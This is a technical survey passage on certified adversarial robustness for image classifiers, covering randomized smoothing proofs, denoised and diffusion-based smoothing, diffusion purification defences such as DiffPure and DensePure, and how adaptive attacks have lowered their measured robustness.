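Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, with σ = 0.5, and F labels 90% of the noisy copies of a clean image x as cat. The attacker replaces x with x + δ, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. The proof assumes nothing about F except the 90% figure, so it uses the worst case. Among all classifiers that label at least 90% of the noisy copies of x as cat, this is the one that labels the fewest noisy copies of x + δ as cat.

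*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes this classifier intuitively as one that answers "cat" on the noisy images that are likely around x but unlikely around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, makes this precise. Let S be the set of noisy images whose probability density around x + δ is at most t times their density around x, with t chosen so that a noisy copy of x falls in S with probability exactly 90%. Then F answers "cat" on noisy copies of x + δ at least as often as those copies fall in S.

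To prove the lemma, let A be the set of noisy images that F labels cat. A gains some points that are not in S and loses some that are. Around x, A has a probability of at least 90%, so the gained points have at least as much total probability as the lost ones. Every gained point has a ratio above t because it lies outside S, while every lost point has a ratio of at most t. Moving the cloud to x + δ therefore multiplies the probability of the gained points by at least t and that of the lost points by at most t, so the gained points still have at least as much probability as the lost ones.

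For Gaussian noise, the ratio at w is

exp((δ·(w − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. It depends only on how far w lies from x in the direction of δ. The set S is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards this boundary and leaves "cat" with a share of at least

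Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ).

An attack of length 0.5 leaves at least 61%, and the share cannot fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.64. In general, a label with a share of p keeps its majority within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With the same numbers, the KL-divergence argument that Zhang and Liang use gives a certified radius of only 0.40, and the total variation argument gives 0.52.

With more than two classes, let q be an upper limit on the share of every other label. The same reasoning, applied once to the leading label and once to its rival, gives

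R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If p is 0.6 and no other label has more than 0.2, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.27. Setting q to 1 − p, as Cohen and colleagues do in practice, gives 0.13.

No better formula is possible without knowing more about F. For every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that produces exactly the same shares around x but changes its answer. For a particular F, the majority may survive perturbations longer than R. In one dimension, with x = 0, a classifier that answers "cat" between −0.82 and 0.82 also gets 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5. It keeps its majority up to a shift of about 0.82, but the certified radius is still 0.64. If F is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes none of its answers and R is exactly the distance from x to its boundary.

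The noise has a much larger ℓ2 norm than any attack it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28. Only its component in the direction of the attack affects the proof, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.5.

### How the data limit the radius

The theorem assumes nothing about the data, the labels or F, but a large radius requires F to be right on most noisy copies, which the data may not allow. If there are two classes, each consisting of a single image, and the images are a distance D apart, the best F puts its boundary halfway between them and is right on a share Φ(D/2σ) of the noisy copies. The certified radius is then σ × D/2σ = D/2 at any noise level, and no defence can exceed this. With many images in each class, stronger noise blurs the differences F relies on, so F is right on a smaller share of the copies.

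An ordinary network is much less accurate on noisy images than the data allow, because it was not trained on such noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images, which gives a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues obtained 4% when they applied the same certificate to a standard ImageNet network without retraining it.

### Why any denoiser is allowed

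Salman and colleagues keep the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser D in front of it. T now adds noise and then applies D, so each vote is F(D(x + noise)). The theorem holds for any function from noisy images to labels, including a random one. F(D(·)) is such a function, so the proof does not change. D can be a neural network, JPEG compression or a rounding step, and the theorem holds however poorly it denoises. A bad denoiser only lowers p, which shrinks the radius or leaves the input without a certificate.

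The order of the steps matters. If the defender denoised first and added the noise afterwards, D might turn a change of length 0.5 in the input into a change of length 3 in its output, and the radius would have to cover the larger change.

D only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender chose, which is much easier than undoing an unknown attack. Salman and colleagues tried two ways of training it. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the clean one. The other, the stability objective, trains D so that F gives the denoised image the same label as the clean image. The stability objective produced images with strange artefacts but higher certified accuracies, because certification depends only on the votes. This objective normally requires gradients from F, so for classifiers whose internals the defender cannot see, Salman and colleagues trained D on substitute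 networks.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, certified at radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, certified at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no denoiser | 4% | 7% |
| Ordinary network, denoiser trained on substitutes | 31% | 45% |
| Ordinary network, denoiser trained with its gradients | 33% | 56% |
| Network trained on noisy images | 52% | 59% |

They also certified predictions from four commercial image-recognition services (Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai) without any knowledge of the models behind them.

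Salman and colleagues call their defence the first input-transformation defence with provable guarantees, but Marzi and colleagues, Bafna and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues had published theorems in 2018, and Zhang and Liang a certificate in 2019. Salman and colleagues also note that Lecuyer and colleagues had already placed a denoising autoencoder before a smoothed classifier, although Lecuyer's group then fine-tuned the classifier. The new result in 2020 was that a fixed, ordinary network could obtain useful certificates on ImageNet.

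### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact share p for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first label 100 noisy copies to pick the most likely class. They then label 100,000 fresh copies, compute a lower confidence limit for that class's share, and use this limit in place of p in the formula. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

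At a confidence level of 99.9%, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower limit of 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With only 100 copies and 90 votes for the class, the limit would be about 0.775 and the radius 0.38. The confidence level applies to each image separately, so up to ten of 10,000 certified images could be expected to have too large a radius.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which is less than 1. The cap is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000. At σ = 0.25 these caps are 0.95 and 0.80, so certified accuracy drops to zero beyond them however good the classifier is. (The summary table of Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 for a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, but the cap at that σ is 1.9, so the entry must belong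 to σ = 1.) The tests of the commercial services used σ = 0.25 and 100 copies per image, which caps the radius at 0.38 at 99.9% confidence.

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, using a single graphics card of the time. Predicting a class without certifying a radius was much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

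An attacker can make the defence abstain. In the cat example, an attack of length 0.6 lies inside the certified radius but may leave "cat" with only 53% of the votes. A sample of 100 is too small to establish such a narrow majority, so the defence would usually give no answer. The defender can require the share to stay above 60% instead of 50%, but this reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

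### Off-the-shelf diffusion models

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, which removed noise much better. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. They are trained to estimate a clean image from versions with different amounts of noise, which is the task that denoised smoothing requires.

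Randomized smoothing produces x + σn, where n is standard Gaussian noise, while a diffusion model at step t takes √α·x + √(1 − α)·n, with α falling as t increases. To match the two, the defender picks the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α. The model of Carlini and colleagues uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes σ = 0.5. This gives α = 0.8 and a scaling factor of about 0.89. Scaling by a known constant is part of D and does not affect the certificate.

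Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image, instead of taking all the remaining steps. Each further step adds fresh noise and made-up detail, so the result looks sharper but may show a different object. The theorem holds for either version, but the one-shot version produces more correct votes. A deterministic procedure with 18 steps did better still at high noise. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised a standard network's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy. Separate theorems cover multi-step purification used as a defence on its own.

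Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with a noise level of 0.5, a classifier was right on 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% of images cleaned by one trained on the full range.

The combination certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 without further training, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. It lost this advantage at large radii, certifying 13.1% at radius 3 compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very strong noise the denoiser fills in content from the wrong class. The classifier was also trained on more data than those of earlier methods, which accounts for part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier trained on that dataset alone certified 55.7%, and one pretrained on a larger collection certified 63.0%.

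*DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second round of smoothing. It purifies the input with a diffusion model and then smooths the classifier's answer around the purified image, so that slightly different purified versions lead to the same label. It reports higher certified accuracy than eight earlier methods.

### Correcting for imperfect denoising

A denoised image is not quite a natural image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the difference out. If n is the noise that the defender added and n̂ is the model's estimate of it, one-shot denoising returns

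x + σ(n − n̂).

The error in the denoised image is therefore the error in the noise estimate multiplied by σ. If the estimate is off by 0.2 in a typical value and σ is 0.25, each value of the image is off by about 0.05, and a denoised CIFAR-10 image is about 2.8 from the clean one in ℓ2, several times the usual certified radius. A proof that relied on the distance between the denoised and clean images would fail here, but the smoothing certificate still holds because it depends only on how often F answers correctly.

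One remedy is to fine-tune F on denoised images. Carlini and colleagues did this for the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8%. For each training image, Hedayatnia and colleagues also draw some noise, adjust it step by step to make the denoised result harder to classify, and train F to label that result correctly. They report the highest certified accuracies to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They adjust the noise only in training, because the theorem requires Gaussian noise at test time.

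### A noise level for each input

Every choice of σ so far has been a compromise between accuracy without an attack and the size of the certified radius. In the ImageNet experiments of Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 gave 82.8% accuracy without an attack but certified no images at radius 1. At σ = 1, some images were certified at radius 3, but accuracy without an attack fell to 60.0%.

The best noise level also differs between images. Suppose the correct class gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are then 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52, so the middle level is best for this image. An image that is easier to recognise under noise would do best with more noise.

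Simply choosing the best σ for the received input breaks the proof, because an attack might change the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if σ is constant within a distance R₁ of the input, and the classifier at that σ has a certified radius of R₂, then the prediction is stable within the smaller of R₁ and R₂. Every input within R₁ receives the same σ, so the defence behaves there like ordinary smoothing with a fixed noise level.

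Sun and colleagues obtain R₁ by treating the choice of σ as a separate classification problem, with a short list of noise levels as the labels, and certifying that choice by smoothing too. If the choice is certified to 0.9 and the label to 0.64, the final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.64. Either certificate can be wrong by chance, so their error probabilities add up, and each gets half of the total allowance. The extra step adds about 60% to the computation needed for inference.

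At radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher than with earlier methods that vary the noise. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The CIFAR-10 gains are relative, so a 20% gain would turn 40% into 48%.

### Certified accuracies since 2019

The table compares figures from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) with the earlier results, and gives the noise level in brackets where it is known. The fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' defence uses the classifier pretrained on a larger collection.

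| Data and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 76.7% (0.25) | 79.3% (0.25) | 70.1% (0.25) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 63.0% (0.25) | 65.5% (0.25) | 56.7% (0.25) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32% | 45.3% (0.25) | 48.7% (0.25) | 44.3% (0.25 or 0.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 32.1% (0.5) | 35.5% (0.5) | 36.8% (0.5) |
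| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% (0.25) | 71.1% (0.25) | – | 55.6% (0.25) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% (0.5) | 54.3% (0.5) | – | 41.1% (0.5) |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% (0.5) | – | 32.7% (0.5) |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% (1.0) | 29.5% (1.0) | – | 24.8% (0.5) |

The 2026 figures are higher than those of 2022 only at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and they rest on a weaker proof. Dhar and colleagues put random components inside the network and derive the radius from a limit on how much the network can stretch distances, rather than from the vote. They show that each block of layers at most doubles a distance, then state the same limit for a stack of blocks. But two blocks that each double a distance multiply it by four. If the network stretches distances by more than the stated factor, the certified radii are too large.

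Their baseline for ordinary smoothing also looks wrong. For ImageNet with σ = 0.5, they list 36.8% at radius 0.5 and nothing at radius 1.0, but Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at radius 1.0 with that noise level. The values appear to be in the wrong columns, which makes the new method's advantage look larger than it is.

### Small changes to every pixel

An ℓ2 certificate is a poor match for ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker can change each of d values by up to ε, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach √d·ε. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this is about 1.74. Carlini and colleagues certified at most 36.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, with the fine-tuned classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and certified accuracy can be no higher at 1.74 because it can only fall as the radius grows. An ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same budget allows an ℓ2 change of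 about 12.2. Even changing every value by a single grey level gives an ℓ2 length of 1.52, at which the best result in the table would be about 38%.

A more careful proof cannot remove the factor √d for Gaussian noise, because the worst-case classifier of Cohen and colleagues exists for every perturbation longer than R, including one that changes all pixels equally. Certifying a budget of 8/255 when the correct class has 90% of the votes would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 9.5 on ImageNet, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

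Changing the kind of noise does not remove the √d factor either, as long as the noise is independent and identically distributed across values, with mean zero and a finite standard deviation s. Consider an attack that adds ε to every value of an image x, and a classifier that subtracts x from the noisy image and averages the result over all d values. It outputs "cat" if this average is below ε/2 and "dog" otherwise. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of s/√d, so by Chebyshev's inequality the classifier outputs "cat" around x, and "dog" around the attacked image, each with probability at least 1 − 4s²/(dε²). If s is below about 0.16·√d·ε, "cat" gets more than 90% of the votes on the clean image, yet the attack still changes the answer. A certificate based only on a 90% vote therefore cannot cover the attack unless s is at least this large. For ε = 8/255, the minimum is about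 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on ImageNet.

More pixels are not always a disadvantage, because a larger picture of the same scene tolerates stronger noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If a 56 × 56 image is enlarged to 224 × 224, averaging each 4 × 4 block divides the noise by four, so the defender can use four times the noise and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same because √d also grows by a factor of four. This becomes difficult when F relies on fine detail that averaging would destroy.

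### Rotations and shifts

For attacks that move the picture instead of altering its pixels, *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds the noise to the parameter of the movement, such as the angle of a rotation. The defender rotates the input by many random angles and takes a vote. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10° and the correct class gets 90% of the votes, the formula gives a radius of 12.8°.

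This holds exactly only if a rotation by 5° followed by one of 7° equals a rotation by 12°. Digital images don't meet this condition, because each rotation interpolates new pixel values on a fixed grid, and rotating the image back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the interpolation error in ℓ2 and use ordinary smoothing to make the base classifier robust to errors of that size. On Restricted ImageNet, they certified half the inputs against rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

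## Purifying inputs with diffusion models

The diffusion defences in the previous section remove noise in one step and get their guarantee from a vote over thousands of noisy copies. Most diffusion defences instead add noise to the input once, remove it in many small steps and pass the resulting image to the base classifier. This takes much less computation than a vote, but a single pass has no smoothing certificate, so researchers have looked for theorems about the diffusion process itself.

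### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process of a diffusion model turns an image into noise in many small steps, from time 0 to time 1. As in the previous section, the result at time t is the image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, all scaled by √α, where σ grows with t.

The reverse process runs from time t back to time 0. It relies on the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density of noisy images at a given noise level. The score points in the direction in which this density rises fastest. Each step moves the image slightly in that direction, undoes some of the shrinking and adds a little fresh noise. Nobody knows the exact score for photographs, so a neural network estimates it.

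Suppose clean inputs are single numbers, half of them −1 and half 1, and the noisy value is 0.3 at σ = 0.5. The score is positive at 0.3, so the process tends to drift towards 1, but the fresh noise sometimes carries it to −1. With an exact score, it ends at 1 about 92% of the time and at −1 about 8%.

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) turned these two processes into a defence called DiffPure. It runs the forward process on the received input up to a chosen time t*, then runs the reverse process back to 0 and classifies the result. t* must be large enough to remove most of the attack but small enough to preserve the content of the picture. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 they set t* = 0.1, which corresponds to σ of about 0.17 for pixels between 0 and 1 under the usual noise schedule for this type of model.

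### Why similar distributions do not preserve the class

Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images falls steadily as the forward process adds noise. They conclude that the noise washes out the attack.

This theorem does not involve labels, so it does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class, as Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) also point out in *NADD*. If the forward process runs until nothing of the input is left, the two distributions are identical, but the reverse process can then return a flawless natural image of a random class. On CIFAR-10, that class would be correct a tenth of the time.

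The theorem also compares whole populations of images. Suppose an attacker could swap every cat picture with a dog picture. The population would be unchanged and the divergence would be zero, but every label would be wrong. A small budget prevents this swap when the classes are far apart, but the theorem doesn't use the budget or the class separation.

The divergence also stays large for a single image. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which at σ = 0.17 gives a divergence of about 52. Zhang and Liang's argument requires a divergence below 0.5.

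A second theorem of Nie and colleagues bounds the ℓ2 distance between the clean image and the purified one. With high probability this distance is at most

‖δ‖ + σC + γC′.

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the attack, C is at least √(2d) for an image with d values, C′ is twice an assumed upper limit on the length of the score, and γ increases with t*. The bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, and it is smallest when the defence adds no noise and changes nothing, so the theorem explains why too much noise is harmful but not why adding any helps. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.17, the term σC alone is at least 13, more than seven times the length of the largest attack.

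Measurements show that purification does not bring an attacked image closer to its clean original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Purification then raised the average ℓ2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to a single value from 0.031 to 0.316. As a collection, the purified images were closer to the clean ones by a standard similarity measure, but across purifiers, greater similarity did not consistently go with greater robustness.

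### The distribution that the reverse process samples from

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, describe exactly what an ideal reverse process returns. Suppose it starts from the attacked input z, scaled by √α but with no noise added. The probability density of ending at x is then proportional to

p(x)·exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²),

where p is the density of clean images. The process therefore favours images that are both common and close to z. It never ends where p is zero, so its output always looks natural.

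This distribution is the posterior over clean images given z, assuming z is a clean image plus Gaussian noise. The formula holds for every z, including attacked images whose perturbations are not Gaussian, because it describes what the process does with an input, regardless of how the input arose.

Xiao and colleagues then consider a purifier that returns the single most probable image under this posterior, its mode. A clean image x is more probable than an image x′ of another class when

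(z − x)·(x′ − x) < σ² log(p(x)/p(x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖²/2.

This inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′. The boundary lies halfway between the two images if they are equally common, and shifts towards x′ if x is more common. When z satisfies the inequality for every x′ of another class, the purifier returns an image of the right class.

That image need not be x itself. A picture of one cat may come back as a slightly different cat, so the full safe region is the union of the regions around all clean images with the right label. If this union contains the whole ball of radius ε around x, no attack within the budget can succeed. The theorem thus covers white-box attacks and concerns the class, as long as its assumptions hold:

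- The density p is smooth (twice continuously differentiable) over the whole input space, and the average squared length of an image is finite. This excludes data that lie exactly on a data manifold, because such data have no density in the full space.
- The reverse process uses the exact score.
- The defence returns the mode of the posterior.
- The base classifier F is right on the natural image that comes back.

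This does not certify a photograph, because checking the inequality requires knowing the density of every image of every other class. Even with a known density, finding the largest safe ball inside the union is typically NP-hard.

Xiao and colleagues address errors in the score with a further theorem, which states that the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the one a trained model produces equals a form of the training loss. The training loss averages the score's error over ordinary noisy images. The proof requires an average over paths that begin at the attacked input, but its last step replaces this with the average over ordinary noisy images. A low training loss does not rule out inputs where the score is unusually wrong, and an attacker can look for them.

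### A common class and a rare one

Let clean inputs take only two values, 0 for class A with probability 0.8 and 2 for class B with probability 0.2. (These point masses are not smooth, but two equally narrow bumps would behave almost identically.) With σ = 1, the purifier compares 0.8·exp(−z²/2) with 0.2·exp(−(z − 2)²/2). The two are equal at

z = 1 + (ln 4)/2 ≈ 1.69.

The midpoint between the classes is 1, so the greater frequency of class A has moved the boundary by 0.69. An attacker must now change a class A input by 1.69 to cause an error, but a class B input by only 0.31. The table compares this purifier with one that returns the nearest clean value.

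| ε | Accuracy under the worst attack, nearest clean value | Accuracy under the worst attack, most probable clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 80% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 0.5 the classes are far enough apart for a perfect defence, but choosing the most probable value gives the wrong answer for every attacked input of class B. At ε = 1.2 this method still has 80% accuracy, but only because it protects class A, and a classifier that always answered A would be just as accurate.

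The boundary lies at 1 + 0.69σ², so more noise makes the imbalance worse. Once σ exceeds about 1.2, the boundary passes 2, and the purifier turns class B inputs into class A even without an attack. In photographs, the same problem could affect unusual members of a common class, such as a cat in an odd pose that resembles a common picture of a dog.

### The mode, a random draw and a vote

A real reverse process returns a random draw from the posterior rather than its mode. In the example, starting from z = 0 without added noise, it returns 0 about 97% of the time. Starting from z = 2, it returns 2 only 65% of the time, although nobody has attacked the input and the mode would give the correct answer.

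DiffPure also adds noise before it reverses the process, which causes more errors. A clean 0 comes back as 0 about 90% of the time, and a clean 2 comes back as 2 about 59% of the time. The purified distribution still matches the clean data exactly, with 80% 0s and 20% 2s, but about one label in six is wrong.

Repeating the draw and taking the most common label removes much of this randomness. With only two possible values and no added noise, the vote changes at 1.69, as the mode does. The two rules can disagree when a class contains several images. If the posterior gives 40% to one cat picture and 20% to each of three dog pictures, the mode is the cat picture, but the vote favours the dog label, which has 60% of the probability.

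The mode depends on the height of the density, while a vote depends on the total probability of each class. Suppose two classes are equally common, but the images of one occupy a region half as wide in every direction. The density there is 2^d times as high, a 925-digit number for CIFAR-10. The mode would then lie in the compact class for almost any input, while the vote would still depend mainly on which class was nearer. The theorem about the mode therefore does not apply to a defence that votes.

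DensePure, a defence built by Xiao and colleagues, runs a ten-step reverse diffusion process 40 times on each noisy copy of the input and takes the majority label. Its certificate is the ordinary smoothing one, which allows any random procedure after the noise is added. Compared with the one-step defence of Carlini and colleagues, using the same diffusion model and classifier, DensePure raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 74.0% to 77.8% at radius 0.5 and from 31.0% to 42.2% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 56.2% to 64.6%.

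This gain depended on the vote. With only one reverse run per noisy copy, using more steps lowered certified accuracy, much as Carlini and colleagues had found. The method needs 400 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

### Guarantees from later papers

Several later papers prove other guarantees. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (Wu, Ye and Gu, 2022) borrows a bound from differential privacy. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far purification moves an average image. Nguyen and colleagues bound the distance from the received input. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) proves that its purifier finds a local peak of the density.

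| Theorem | Quantity it concerns | Does it cover worst-case attacks? | Does it concern the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, divergence | Difference between clean and attacked populations after noise | Yes, for any attacked population | No |
| Nie and colleagues, distance | Distance from the clean image to the purified one | Yes, but the bound is never below the attack's size | No |
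| Xiao and colleagues | Label of the most probable clean image | Yes, within the stated region | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Probability of a wrong label | Yes, up to a stated ℓ2 length | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Distance from the clean image to the purified one | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Distance from the received input to the purified one | It allows any input, attacked or not | No |
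| Hoang and colleagues | Recovery of a local density peak | Only if the received input meets local assumptions | No |

The result of Wu and colleagues compares the probability of a wrong label with and without an attack. In a corrected form, it states that for any attack of ℓ2 length up to r and any positive number c,

P(wrong under attack) ≤ e^c·P(wrong on the clean input) + Φ(r/2σ − cσ/r).

The proof relies only on the Gaussian noise of the forward process, because of the data processing inequality. If r = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, the last term is 0.04, so a defence that is wrong on 5% of the draws for a clean image is wrong on at most 17.6% under attack. The Neyman–Pearson argument of Cohen and colleagues gives a tighter bound of 12.6% from the same information.

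The paper's printed formula divides by the variance of the noise, but it should divide by the standard deviation. In this example it gives about 0.00005 instead of 0.04, and the smaller value can't be correct. A classifier that is wrong on 1.2% of the clean draws can be wrong on 4.0% under such an attack, but the printed formula gives a maximum of only 3.3%.

Even the corrected bound guarantees little for DiffPure at its usual setting. DiffPure misclassifies about 11% of clean CIFAR-10 images. For an image with that error rate at σ = 0.17, the best possible bound of this type keeps the error below one half only for attacks with ℓ2 norm below 0.21. Changing every pixel value by one grey level exceeds this limit. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger attacks but also raise the error on clean images.

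The theorem applies only to purification that starts from the noisy input, as DiffPure does. Wu and colleagues also propose a guided version, which starts from pure noise and uses the received image to steer the reverse process. They report 89.62% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but against an attack that did not account for the purifier. They leave a certificate for the guided version to future work.

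Consistency Purification replaces the many reverse steps with one network trained to jump to the end of a deterministic version of the process. Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an example in which the clean value is either −1 or 1. Their purifier returns whichever of the two is on the same side of zero as the noisy input. Ordinary one-step denoising returns the posterior mean. For a noisy value of 0.5 at σ = 1, that mean is 0.46, which matches neither clean value.

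Their theorem applies Markov's inequality to show that the probability of moving a clean image by more than r is at most the average distance moved, over clean images and Gaussian noise, divided by r. In the example with σ = 1, noise carries a clean 1 across zero 16% of the time, and the purifier then moves it by 2. The average distance is therefore 0.32, and the theorem limits the probability of moves longer than 1 to 32%. If an attacker first shifts the input from 1 to −0.2, the purifier returns −1 in 58% of draws. The theorem does not limit this case because its average includes no attacks. The paper's certified accuracies come from the smoothing certificate instead.

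Nguyen and colleagues use much more noise than DiffPure and compensate by pulling the image back towards the received input during the early reverse steps. They aim for a random distance from that input, between a lower limit meant to remove the attack and an upper limit meant to preserve the content. They prove that the purified image stays within the upper limit with high probability. If the received input carries an attack, staying near it does not guarantee that the purified image will be classified correctly.

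The proof also appears to bound the length of a Gaussian noise vector with a result that holds only in one dimension, although the length grows with the number of values. For the sum of two independent noise vectors with standard deviation s in each value, the bound implies a length below 6s with probability over 99.9%. For a CIFAR-10 image, the actual length is about 78s. In any case, the lower limit is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only about 0.5% for a process with 38 steps.

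PurSAMERE searches near the received input for an image that changes little, on average, when the defence adds noise and a denoiser removes it. Hoang and colleagues prove that this search recovers a local peak of the density as the noise shrinks to zero, under local assumptions about the score model. However, the peak may belong to the wrong class. In their one-dimensional illustration, the density has peaks at 0.25 and 0.75. If these belonged to different classes, an attack that moved an input from 0.25 to 0.55 would put it on the slope of the peak at 0.75.

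### Measured robustness

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 as the base classifier. The best comparable network trained on attacked images without extra data kept 65.24%. Later evaluations, which Liu and Wei summarise, found much lower accuracy for DiffPure.

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | How the attacker handled the purifier | Accuracy under attack |
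|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack by Nie and colleagues | Treated purification as the identity function when computing gradients | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack by Nie and colleagues | Approximate gradients through the reverse process, averaged over 20 draws | 70.64% |
| Gradient attack recommended by Lee and Kim | Full gradients, averaged over draws | 46.84% |
| Re-evaluation by the developers of a rival purifier, ADBM | Adaptive attack with averaging | 45.83% |
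| Deterministic white-box attack | Knew the random draws | 16.8% |

The first two attacks used the same classifier, budget and t*. Liu and Wei quote the last three figures without giving the classifier or sample size for each, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The larger gaps are too wide to be sampling error, which is about two percentage points either way for 512 images.

Part of the fall from 70.64% to about 46% comes from better gradients. Storing every step of a long reverse process takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues computed the gradient by solving a second equation. This method introduces numerical errors, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it can overstate accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

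Randomness explains the further fall to 16.8%. In the deterministic attack, the attacker knows the actual draws as well as their distribution. Suppose a defence uses one of two equally likely draws. One perturbation causes an error only on the first draw, and another only on the second. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, but an attacker who has to guess it succeeds only half the time. Some of the robustness due to randomness can therefore be real, provided the draws stay secret and the defender makes new ones for every query.

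Liu and Wei argue that much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purification reflects poor attacks. In their measurements, the purifier's internal randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as small differences between inputs did, and averaging gradients over random draws did not remove the difficulty this creates for attacks. Consistent with this, when Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, even though clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%.

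Liu and Wei found that purification with fixed randomness still shrank a neighbourhood of CIFAR-10 images from an ℓ2 radius of about 1.00 to 0.24, although it moved the whole neighbourhood away from the clean image. In the two-step pattern, S(x) would then be a smaller ball around a different centre. However, they measured this on sampled images, and a proof would need the shrinkage to hold in every direction. According to their analysis, purification mainly shrinks changes that leave the data manifold, and changes along it largely survive.

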